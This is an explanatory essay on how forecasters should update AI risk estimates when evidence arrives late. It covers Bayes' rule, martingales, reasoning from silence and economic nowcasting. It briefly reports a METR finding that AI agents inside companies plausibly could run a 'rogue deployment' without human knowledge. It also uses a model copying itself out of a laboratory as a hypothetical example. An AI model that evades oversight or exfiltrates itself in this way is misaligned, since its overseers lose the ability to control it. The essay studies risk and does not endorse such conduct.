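# Updating AI risk estimates when evidence arrives unevenly and late

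## What AI risk estimates draw on and when each kind of evidence arrives

Estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) draw on test results, business figures, accident records, AI companies' internal findings, and specialists' opinions. This evidence reaches the public at very different speeds. A test score may appear on the day a company releases a model, while the company's observations of an unreleased model can stay private for a year or permanently. Forecasters and policymakers who want a current estimate therefore have to combine information about last week with information about last year, then revise the estimate when the missing information arrives.

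METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier rate. The faster pace began around October 2025, about 13 months before this evidence arrived in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed to earlier hints in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models, which had reported speed-ups of at least 1.5 times and then about 1.7 times. Nobody could have seen the change in its first month, because a change of pace becomes visible only after several models. Mowshowitz granted that even in November, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been a single jump followed by the old rate, but the unreleased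 models made that hard to defend.

### Risk, capability and timing

A risk estimate is the probability that a stated harm will happen by a stated date, such as a 3% chance that an AI-assisted attack kills more than 1,000 people before the end of 2028. If the harm or the date is missing, nobody can later score the estimate, and it is hard to know which evidence is relevant to it.

Much of what people read as news about AI risk is a forecast of AI capabilities or their timing, not of risk itself. A capability forecast concerns what systems will be able to do. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, guessed that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer 24 hours. By early March, Cotra already thought this forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). A timing forecast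 concerns when a given capability will arrive. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) expect that at some point in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, an AI company would rather give up all its human researchers than its automated ones.

Neither is a probability of harm. If a harm requires some capability C, then for any date T

$$P(\text{harm by } T) = P(C \text{ by } T) \times P(\text{harm by } T \mid C \text{ by } T).$$

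Suppose news about the pace of progress raises the chance of C by the end of 2028 from 30% to 60%, and the chance of harm given C is 10%. The risk estimate then rises from 3% to 6%. The same news might raise the chance of C by the end of 2045 only from 95% to 97%, which would barely change the risk estimate unless an early arrival leaves less time to build safeguards and so raises the chance of harm given C. Lifland and colleagues believe companies are not on track to make such a system safe, but measuring the pace of progress does little to settle that claim, which is about the chance of harm given C.

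In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Reference date, publication lag, vintage, revision

The *reference date* of a piece of evidence is the date or period it describes. If a census form asks who slept in the house on a particular night, that night is the reference date, however long the counting takes. The *publication lag* is the time between the reference date and the day the evidence becomes available. Pupils who sit an exam in June and get their marks in August have a lag of two months. A *vintage* is the data as they stood on a given day, before later additions and corrections. A league table in a Sunday paper, printed before that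 day's matches, is one example. A *revision* is a change to a published figure or an existing forecast. An electricity supplier makes a revision when it corrects an estimated bill after a meter reading.

One document can have several lags. METR reviewed Anthropic's models as of 15 July, Anthropic published its account of them in August, and METR published its judgement on 5 November, 16 weeks after the reference date. Surveys of the whole field also go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on evidence published before December 2025, so a minister who opened it in November 2026 was reading about the field as it stood a year earlier.

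Estimates can change substantially even when the models haven't. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. When METR introduced a new set of tasks and new testing infrastructure in January 2026, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. If a writer quotes a doubling time without saying which version of the estimate it comes from, readers can't tell whether a shorter time reflects faster progress or better measurement.

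### The main streams of evidence

METR (2025) planned to start its own risk assessments from real-world impacts, tests of the most advanced models, extrapolation, and information requested from companies. The table divides the same kinds of evidence into narrower categories. The lags are order-of-magnitude estimates, and some cases fall well outside them.

| Stream | What it measures | Typical lag | Later revision | Distance from actual harm |
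|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Share of a fixed set of test tasks that a model solves | Days after release; months or more for unreleased models | Rare for a single score; combined indices shift as models and tests enter | Far: ability under test conditions |
| Time-horizon measurements | Length of task a model completes at a stated success rate | Days to weeks after release | Yes; a new task set moves the whole series | Far, though the tasks resemble real work |
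| Company revenue | What customers pay for AI | Weeks after the quarter for listed companies; irregular for private ones | Occasional restatements | Far: a sign of how widely AI is in use |
| Surveys of use at work | Share of workers or firms who say they use AI | One month to several | Some reweighting; new wording can break the series | Middling: shows where harm could occur |
| Productivity trials | Difference in speed or output between people with and without AI | Months to more than a year | Rare; trials of newer models replace old ones | Middling: a real effect, seldom a harmful one |
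| Incident reports | Harms and near misses that someone noticed and recorded | Days to years | Heavy; late reports keep filling in past months | Near, but only for the recorded part |
| Internal laboratory data | Abilities, use and failures of unreleased models | Months to more than a year; some never appears | Yes, with later disclosures and outside reviews | Varies: from test scores to actual misbehaviour |
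| Expert surveys | What specialists believe | Months from answer to publication | Answers stay fixed; a new round replaces them | Can address harm directly, but only as opinion |

The evidence that arrives quickly is mostly only distantly related to harm. A forecaster who updates on the day of each model release is updating on abilities, and has to judge how those abilities will translate into damage before the slower evidence arrives to test that judgement. This inference is weak, because performance in tests before release does not reliably predict either usefulness or risk in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They also find the evidence much stronger for some risks than for others. Researchers have solid observational evidence on AI-generated media and cyberattacks, but for dangers that depend on future abilities they have to rely on modelling, laboratory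 studies and theory. This is one source of what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on thin evidence and remaining exposed while waiting for more.

Data from inside AI companies can provide the most direct evidence of dangers that have not yet appeared elsewhere. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Public benchmark scores could not have supported that conclusion, because it partly concerns how companies use and monitor their own systems.

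Expert surveys can cover exactly the harm and date of interest, but the answers are only as clear as the questions. For a pilot study of how faster AI research might play out, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) had to define progress between two models as the factor by which a developer would have needed to scale up computing power to match the later model using the earlier model's algorithms, given a team with about three months to adapt. Two experts who read that definition differently may give different answers even if they expect the same progress.

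### Bayes' rule in odds form

How far should a piece of evidence move an estimate? Bayes' rule answers this, and it is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

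The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability that a laboratory's pace of progress has doubled. The laboratory's next model then scores well above the old trend. The forecaster thinks such a score had a 60% chance if the pace has doubled and a 20% chance if it has not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4 and the probability rises to 3/7, or about 43%. If the score had been equally likely either way, the ratio would have been 1 and the estimate would not have changed, however high the score.

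### Four difficulties

The arithmetic is simple. The likelihood ratio is the hard part, and with AI evidence it can go wrong in at least four ways.

**Lateness.** At METR's doubling time of 131 days, time horizons double about three times in 13 months. If that rate holds, a risk estimate that relies on evidence arriving 13 months late is based on models with about an eighth of the current time horizon. The delay also depends on who needs the evidence. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act provide for quarterly confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks that large developers find in their internal use of AI. Officials may therefore learn of these risks within a few months, long before the public does, if the public learns of them at all.

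Some evidence arrives on time but is weak. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected to how much weight the company gave a survey of its own staff. METR said that the sample was small, the questions coarse and the framing poor, and that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also doubts the staff figures. Anthropic's researchers put their average productivity gain from one model, Mythos, at about 4 times, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated 1.6 times. If people tend to report large gains whether or not they have them, a report of a large gain has a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

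Careful measurement also has limits. In an estimate Cotra cites, METR put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly exhausted the test, and few tasks were long enough to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The problem has not gone away. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a November update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the rest of the title describes those capabilities as harder to measure.

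**Dependence between sources.** Five pieces published after METR's report shared its central measurement, which METR had made from Anthropic's records. The day after the report appeared, its main figure was in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Lorica's newsletter *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and Cotra's essay *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Mowshowitz followed on 9 November and Lifland and colleagues on 10 November. Some of the five added arguments and further data. Lifland and colleagues named the METR report as the biggest single reason for their new forecast, and Cotra had thanked Lifland for comments on the essay.

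In the example above, a forecaster who reads the same score again in a newsletter and multiplies by 3 a second time gets odds of 9 to 4, or 69%. The right answer is still 43%, because someone who already knows the score should expect to see it repeated under either hypothesis. Partial overlap is harder to handle than repetition. Epoch AI, a research group, found a speed-up in several measures of AI ability, including its own index and METR's time horizon, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Measures that all rely heavily on programming and mathematics can agree with one another without showing how AI performs on other tasks.

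**Selective reporting can weaken evidence.** Suppose the laboratory in the example ran ten tests and published only the best result. If each test independently had a 20% chance of an above-trend score with no change of pace, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of the ten scored above trend. With a doubled pace, that would be almost certain. Although the published score is genuine, its likelihood ratio drops from 3 to about 1.1, so the forecaster should go from 20% to about 22%, not to 43%.

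Real selection is rarely this simple, and it affects wording as well as numbers. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher. Incident databases are also selective, for other reasons. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that databases that draw on the news over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English.

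The evidence that reaches outsiders may become more selective. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies publish at least high-level information on the capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of such models. Without such disclosure, outsiders can infer little from the absence of reported accidents, because it is evidence of safety only to the extent that an accident would have been reported. Regulators currently have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist.

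## What probability theory requires of someone who learns late

In any given month, some of the evidence about AI risk exists but hasn't been released. People can't update on a report they haven't seen, but they can work out what it might contain, how likely each version is, and what their estimate would be after reading each one. Probability theory constrains those answers more tightly than most people expect. It also lets them calculate how much a month without news should change their estimate.

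### Today's estimate as an average of later ones

In the earlier example, an above-trend score raised a forecaster's probability that a laboratory's pace had doubled from 20% to 43%. Before the score came out, its overall chance of being above trend was 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 28%. An ordinary score, which had a 72% chance, would have lowered the forecaster's probability to 0.08/0.72, or 11%. The average of 43% and 11%, weighted by the chance of each score, is 20%, the forecaster's original probability.

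This is no accident of the numbers. For any hypothesis H and any evidence E that might arrive,

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E).$$

The left side is today's probability, and the right side is the average of the probabilities the forecaster might have tomorrow. If $p_t$ is the forecaster's credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) at time $t$, then

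$$p_t = \mathbb{E}_t[p_{t+1}],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average by the forecaster's own lights at time $t$. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The property holds over any number of steps, so a forecaster who expects next year's incident data to raise the estimate on average should raise it now.

Probability theory allows a rational forecaster to predict the direction of the next revision, though people often think it doesn't. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. There is a 99% chance that their credence will rise by one point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the average change is zero even though the direction is almost certain.

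### How much more worried a forecaster can expect to become

Carlsmith noticed that many people become much more worried about an AI catastrophe after trying a new model, even if they would have predicted that the model would be about as good as it is. If they could have predicted it, why weren't they already that worried?

The averaging rule limits how much of this a coherent person can expect. Let $p$ be today's credence that some harm will happen, and let $q$ be the chance that this credence will at some point reach $k$ times $p$. Count each future at the moment the credence first gets there. From that moment the harm has to follow at least $kp$ of the time, or the credence was too high. These futures alone therefore contribute at least $q \times kp$ to today's probability of harm, which is only $p$. So

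$$q \times kp \le p, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad q \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. The limit is strictest for very small probabilities. Carlsmith applies it to the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, or one in five million. A person with that estimate must be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. (Thorstad later called the figure too generous, and doubts that such estimates make methodological sense.) The limit also applies to pessimists, so someone 99.99% certain of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

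Carlsmith thinks people break the rule because a distant danger feels abstract, and the example in the essay uses GPT-6, then still years away. Someone is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If asked today, they would put catastrophe at 20% given such a model and 10% otherwise, for a total of 18%. But when the model is in front of them they will in fact jump to 50%. If that reaction is the right one, today's figure should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. The inconsistency could cost them money. At 20%, they'd happily agree to sell for \$30, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, a ticket that pays \$100 in a catastrophe. When the time comes, they will think the ticket is worth \$50. (The example leaves aside how anyone would collect.)

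Carlsmith had made this mistake too. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems exist. On reflection, Carlsmith expected to be much more frightened than that when facing billions of machines better than people at science and strategy. The 5% estimate more than doubled soon after the report came out, and in 2021 Carlsmith should have given that change a probability below one half.

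Some foreseeable increases in worry are coherent. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you'll see a sign saying so after the first mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8%. You have an 80% chance of seeing no sign, which would raise your credence to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing the sign, which would lower it to zero. The average stays at 8%. The likely increase is by a factor of 1.25, the most that the bound permits for an increase that has an 80% chance, since 1/1.25 is 80%.

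Many moderate views about AI hold that a harm requires some capability C. In that case, C's arrival alone can multiply the risk estimate only by 1/P(C). A forecaster who thought C 80% likely may raise the estimate by a quarter when it arrives, while one who thought it 10% likely may raise it tenfold. If the first forecaster instead raises the risk estimate from 8% to 50%, either something besides C accounts for the rest of the increase, such as new evidence that safeguards fail, or the old 8% was wrong.

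The boat example works only because the size of the waterfall stays hidden until late. If passengers could hear a big waterfall from a mile away, a quiet first mile would be reassuring. It is an open question whether AI risk gives such warning, though Carlsmith expects at least some clues to arrive early.

### Objections

**Future fear may be a bias.** People who are afraid of flying know they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand, because the increase won't come from evidence. The averaging rule covers only later credences that the forecaster would endorse. Carlsmith accepts this, and mostly trusts the later self because it will have seen more. But someone who defers to a future self who is alarmed by a new system must also defer to one who is relieved by it.

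Carlsmith also suggests that people should generally expect to move towards whatever they now believe, so a sceptic who keeps getting more worried should take it as a warning sign. Commenters on the essay objected that many paths go the wrong way for years. If a danger could strike at any time before a deadline, an observer becomes steadily calmer right up to the day it strikes. Both sides have a point. Across the futures in which H is true, the average of the next credence is

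$$p_t + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_{t+1})}{p_t},$$

which is never below $p_t$. In the laboratory example it is 30%, up from 20%. But a few large jumps can supply all of that average while most individual steps point away from the truth.

**Rational people can learn very slowly.** Basil Halperin raised this objection in a comment on the essay, citing research on interest rates. Professional forecasters make errors that look predictable afterwards, which many economists have taken as a sign of irrationality. In *Learning about the Long Run*, Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) simulated forecasters who follow Bayes' rule exactly but don't know what process generates the data. These forecasters began in 1951 thinking large, lasting shifts in interest rates unlikely, which was sensible after a long history of metal-backed money. As rates rose and fell over the following decades, they made the same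 main errors as the real forecasters. In simulations where the researchers knew the true process, forecasters were still far from the truth after 70 years. Those who began by expecting too little persistence in rates reacted too weakly to news, and those who expected too much reacted too strongly. Forecasters who happened to start with the correct belief did neither.

The averaging rule still holds, because it applies to the average across all the worlds a forecaster thought possible. Only one of those worlds happens, and in it a reasonable starting belief can be wrong in the same direction for decades. A long run of revisions towards earlier AI dates may therefore come from correct updating on a poor starting model. This doesn't excuse the people Carlsmith had in mind, because the interest-rate forecasters were surprised by what happened, whereas Carlsmith's sceptic had predicted the new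 model's abilities and became more worried anyway.

**Estimates also change because people think again.** Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in $10^{50}$, then correct themselves to one in $10^{40}$. By the 1/k bound, a change that large had less than a one-in-a-billion chance, but it happened only because people can't reason well about such numbers. The bound applies only to someone who has already drawn every conclusion from what they know, which nobody has. Carlsmith advises someone whose old estimate now looks silly to say "oops" and move all the way to the better one. Keeping the new number closer to the old one to make the record look tidy would preserve the mistake.

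### What silence is worth

Evidence that hasn't arrived can also be informative. Say the question is whether a serious event, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory, happened in one particular month. The forecaster starts at 30%. If it did happen, there is a 20% chance that the public knows after one month, 50% after six months and 80% after 24. If it didn't happen, no report appears. (These disclosure rates are for illustration; estimating real ones is a difficult job in itself.) With $F(t)$ for the chance that a real event is public after $t$ months, the estimate after $t$ months of silence is

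$$\frac{0.3 \times (1 - F(t))}{0.3 \times (1 - F(t)) + 0.7}.$$

| Months of silence | Chance that a real event is public by then | Overall chance of silence | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 94% | 25.5% |
| 6 | 50% | 85% | 17.6% |
| 24 | 80% | 76% | 7.9% |

After two years without a report, the forecaster should still put the probability that the event happened at about 7.9%. If the remaining 20% of such events never become public, that estimate will not change however long the silence lasts.

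The averaging rule holds here too. At one month, there is a 6% chance of a report, which would raise the estimate to 100%, and a 94% chance of silence, which would lower it to 25.5%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by these chances, is 30%.

With these figures, it is easy to count the same silence twice. Six months of silence include the first month, so a forecaster already at 25.5% should multiply the odds by 0.5/0.8, not by 0.5. It is also easy to treat all recent history alike, although the last few weeks look safe mostly because reports have not had time to come in. Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 started at 30% for both December 2024 and November 2026. If no reports have arrived about either month, the estimates should now be 7.9% for December 2024 and 25.5% for November 2026.

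### Repeated false alarms

Often nothing bad happens soon after a warning, and people then hold that against whoever gave it. Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024) describes a doctor who advises a patient not to take 100 mg of an untested drug. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then advises against 250 mg, and later 500 mg, and the patient takes each dose and is fine. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

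How much credibility the doctor should have lost depends on how confident the warnings were. In Alexander's example about the war in Ukraine, one theory is that each new type of Western weapon carries a 2% chance that Russia uses a tactical nuclear weapon, and the other is that the chance is zero. An observer gives the two theories even odds, and three deliveries pass without a nuclear strike. The likelihood ratio is 0.98³, or about 0.94, so the odds on the first theory move only from 50–50 to about 48.5–51.5. Halving those odds would take about 35 deliveries without a strike.

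Three quiet deliveries count much more heavily against an alarmist who warned of a 90% chance each time. They multiply the odds that the alarmist is right by 0.1³, leaving about one chance in a thousand. Warnings should therefore include a probability. If people say only that something "could" happen, listeners can't tell afterwards whether they meant 2% or 90%, and tend to choose whichever reading suits them.

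Alexander uses the argument to answer people who mock AI safety advocates for having worried about models trained with $10^{23}$ operations, then $10^{24}$, then $10^{25}$. As with the drug, the chance of harm should rise at each step, so safety at one level is weak evidence of safety at the next. Alexander doesn't extend this defence to every repeated warning. Someone who predicts at each election that the winners will abolish democracy can't point to anything comparable that keeps increasing, and ought to lose credibility at whatever rate their stated probability implies. The defence of AI warnings therefore depends on the premise that more capable systems are more dangerous, and anyone who rejects that premise should be more reassured by the years in which the predicted harm didn't occur.

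### How much a belief should move

The martingale rule fixes the average of the next estimate but not how much estimates should move along the way. The 1/k bound partly limits that movement. A credence can go from 20% to 30% with probability at most 2/3. The bound also applies to the chance that the harm doesn't happen, so a move back from 30% to 20%, which raises that chance from 70% to 80%, has probability at most 7/8. One of Carlsmith's readers pointed out that ten such round trips have less than a 0.5% chance of happening. Someone who expects to alternate between two such estimates every week for a year is therefore not reasoning coherently.

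Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this idea into an exact equation. They measure the movement of a belief by adding up its squared changes, and its uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a single step from $p$ to $p'$, a few lines of algebra give

$$(p'-p)^2 - \big[\,p(1-p) - p'(1-p')\,\big] = (2p-1)(p-p').$$

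The average of $p'$ is $p$, so the right side averages zero. Adding up the steps,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_0(1-p_0) - p_T(1-p_T)\,\big].$$

Expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. People who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

Augenblick and Rabin give the example of two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first coin comes up tails, the belief drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it comes up heads, the belief rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

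A forecaster's estimate of some AI risk might go from 30% to 15%, then to 40%, then to 60%. The movement is 0.15² + 0.25² + 0.20², or 0.125, while uncertainty rises from 0.21 to 0.24. The forecaster has reversed direction and ended up less certain, which looks bad.

This path alone proves nothing, because the equation describes averages over many paths. With suitable evidence, a perfect Bayesian could follow it with a probability of up to 21%, the product of the largest chances the rule permits for the three steps (82%, 37.5% and 67%). An extreme path could be strong evidence against Bayesian updating. From a start of 30%, Augenblick and Rabin's formula gives total movement above about 2.5 at most a 5% chance, but reaching that would take more than 60 swings of 20 points. A single path with very little movement is never suspicious, since some kinds of evidence make a long, smooth drift likely.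 To judge real people, researchers have to pool many paths. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is a total movement of at least 3, which would take 24 paths like this one.

The equation still holds for someone who learns late. Augenblick and Rabin note that a person who misses a signal, or checks only every other month, has the same beliefs as a rational person with a slower source of information. Their beliefs move later and in larger steps. The equation can therefore test whether a forecaster's revisions are consistent with one another, but not whether the forecaster is well informed.

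The timing of the evidence also determines how a sensible estimate moves. Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* (2024) starts from 50% and moves in one-point steps. The initial uncertainty is 0.25 and each step uses up 0.0001, so reaching certainty takes 2,500 steps on average, or four or five a week over ten years. Lawrence Chan replied with a case in which the catastrophe is equally likely to strike at any moment in the next ten years and nothing else is informative. The estimate then typically changes by about a tenth of a point a week, and half the time it makes one very large jump. Expected movement is 0.25 in both cases. Kwa thinks Chan's case is rarely realistic for people who follow AI closely, since news about it arrives most weeks. That seems right for capabilities, but Chan's case may be more realistic for harms that stay hidden until they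 happen.

### Closing windows and median dates

Chan's example is a common type of question, about whether something will happen before a deadline. If a forecaster thinks a serious incident has a 2% chance in each of the next 24 months, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.98^{24}$, or 38%. After a year without an incident, the chance for the remaining 12 months is 22%. The estimate has to fall because an incident would have raised it to 100%, and the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the original 38%. A forecaster who still says 38% after that year has in effect doubled the monthly chance to about 4%, and should have a reason for doing so.

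This calculation assumes that people hear of an incident at once. If reports arrive on the schedule in the table, hearing nothing about last month rules out only about a fifth of that month's risk, so the estimate should fall more slowly. News about capabilities can also raise the estimate while the window is closing, as the missing sign does in Carlsmith's boat example.

A forecaster can coherently expect their median date for a capability to change on average, but not their probability that it arrives by a given date. The median is the date by which they give the capability a 50% chance of having arrived. Suppose someone puts 60% on 2030 and 40% on 2050, and expects a report next month to settle the matter. Their median today is 2030. After the report it will be 2030 with probability 60% and 2050 with probability 40%, which averages 2038, eight years later than today's median. Their probability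 of arrival by the end of 2030 is 60% now and will be 100% or 0% next month, which still averages 60%.

The mean date does obey the averaging rule, provided the forecaster is sure the capability will arrive eventually. But Augenblick and Rabin show that there is no general limit on how much a mean can swing. Large swings may be normal if the forecaster always thought very distant dates possible, so judging whether they are requires knowing how wide the original range was.

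The median arrival date also moves later when nothing happens. With a constant 10% chance each year, the median is always about six and a half years away, so each uneventful year moves the date back by a year. The shift is larger if the forecaster is also learning what the yearly chance is. Epoch AI explains a simple way to do this, Laplace's rule of succession, using the example of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). After N years without it, the chance for the next year is 1/(N + 2). The median is then N + 1 years away, and each further uneventful year moves the date back by two. A forecaster who publishes only a median can therefore revise it repeatedly in the same direction without making any error that an outsider could detect. If the forecaster also publishes the probability of arrival by a fixed date, outsiders can apply the averaging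 rule and the 1/k bound to it.

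## How economists estimate the present from staggered data

Economists, like AI forecasters, have to judge the present from evidence that arrives unevenly and late. The broadest measure of how an economy is doing is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) normally publishes its first estimate about four weeks after a quarter ends, so someone who wants to know in mid-February whether the economy is shrinking has to wait until the end of April for an official answer.

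Other evidence arrives in the meantime. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) records how long the main US data series took to appear in January 2011.

| Series | Days after the end of the month or quarter it describes |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia Fed business survey | −10 |
| Consumer confidence survey | −5 |
| Survey of purchasing managers in manufacturing | 3 |
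| Unemployment and payroll employment | 7 |
| Industrial production, retail sales | 14 |
| GDP | 28 |
| Consumer spending | 29 |
| Imports and exports | 43 |

The Philadelphia survey has a negative lag because it comes out before its month is over. On any given day, some columns of the dataset run to the current month while others stop one or two months earlier, so the dataset has a *ragged edge*. Unexpected release delays can also change the edge. After a government shutdown, the first GDP figure for the third quarter of 2025 came out on 23 December instead of 30 October, according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025).

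A *nowcast* is an estimate of the present or the very recent past, made before the definitive figures exist. Central banks traditionally made nowcasts with bridge equations, which are regressions of quarterly GDP on one or a few monthly series. If the March figure for a series is missing, forecasters have to fill it in with a separate small model. This method gives them no consistent way to predict each coming release or to decide how much a surprise should change the nowcast.

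### The dynamic factor model

Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2007), in *Nowcasting*, put about 200 monthly US series into a single model. This is feasible because economic series mostly rise and fall together, so a few hidden common factors can account for most of their movement. The first equation links the series to the factors:

$$x_t = \mu + \Lambda F_t + \xi_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of all the series in month $t$, $\mu$ contains their averages, and $F_t$ contains the common factors, of which Giannone and colleagues used two. The matrix $\Lambda$ gives the strength of each series' response to each factor. Whatever is peculiar to one series, including its measurement error, goes into $\xi_t$. The second equation describes how the factors change:

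$$F_t = A F_{t-1} + B u_t.$$

This month's factors depend on last month's, through $A$, and on new shocks $u_t$. If the economy was weak in February, it is probably still weak in March. The nowcast of GDP growth is a constant plus a weighted sum of the estimated factors, with weights from an ordinary regression on past quarters.

Giannone and colleagues handle the ragged edge by changing a single quantity, the variance of the series-specific term:

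$$\mathrm{Var}(\xi_{i,t}) = \begin{cases} \psi_i & \text{if series } i \text{ is available for month } t,\\ \infty & \text{if it is not.}\end{cases}$$

The model treats a missing figure as a measurement with infinite error, so the figure gets no weight, and the second equation fills the gap with a forecast from the previous month's factors. Economists can therefore keep recent data even when some columns end earlier than others.

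Giannone and colleagues estimate the model in two steps. They first cut every series back to the last month that all of them cover, and estimate the model's parameters from the resulting data. They then restore the more recent figures and estimate the factors from all the data, using the Kalman smoother, a version of the Kalman filter that also uses later data to improve estimates of earlier months.

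### The Kalman filter, step by step

The filter is easiest to follow with one factor and one series. Let $m$ and $P$ be the mean and variance of the current estimate, $\lambda$ the strength with which the series responds to the factor, and $R$ the variance of the series' own error. (The average $\mu$ is zero here.)

1. Carry the estimate forward to the new month. The mean becomes $Am$, and the variance becomes $A^2P$ plus the variance of the new shock. Call these $m$ and $P$ again.
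2. Predict the figure that is about to come out, which is $\lambda m$.
3. When the figure $y$ arrives, subtract the prediction. The difference, $y - \lambda m$, is the *news*.
4. Multiply the news by the weight $K = \lambda P/(\lambda^2 P + R)$ and add the result to $m$.
5. Reduce the variance from $P$ to $(1 - K\lambda)P$.

The weight is large when the old estimate was uncertain and the new figure is accurate. If the figure is missing, $R$ is infinite and $K$ is zero, so the estimate from the first step doesn't change.

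Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much uplift a new generation of AI models gives programmers in their everyday work. The forecaster measures uplift in standard deviations from an initial best guess, so the starting belief is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Within days of the models' release, a benchmark score comes in at 2 on this scale, with an error variance of 1 because a test is an imperfect guide to real work. The score is 2 above the prediction of 0, and this difference is the news. The news gets a weight of 1/(1 + 1), or one half, so the estimate rises to 1 and its variance falls to 0.5.

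Months later, researchers publish a field study of programmers at companies. It measures uplift more directly than the benchmark, so its error variance is only 0.25. Its result is 0.4, but the forecaster now expects 1, so the news is −0.6. The weight on this news is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds, so the estimate falls by 0.4, from 1 to 0.6, and its variance falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. Someone who had not seen the benchmark would have raised their estimate from the original guess of 0 after reading the same study.

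The final estimate would be 0.6 in either order, but the weights would differ. If the field study had come first, its weight would have been 0.8, and the benchmark's would have been one sixth instead of one half. How far a release should move an estimate therefore depends on both the quality of the release and what the forecaster already knows.

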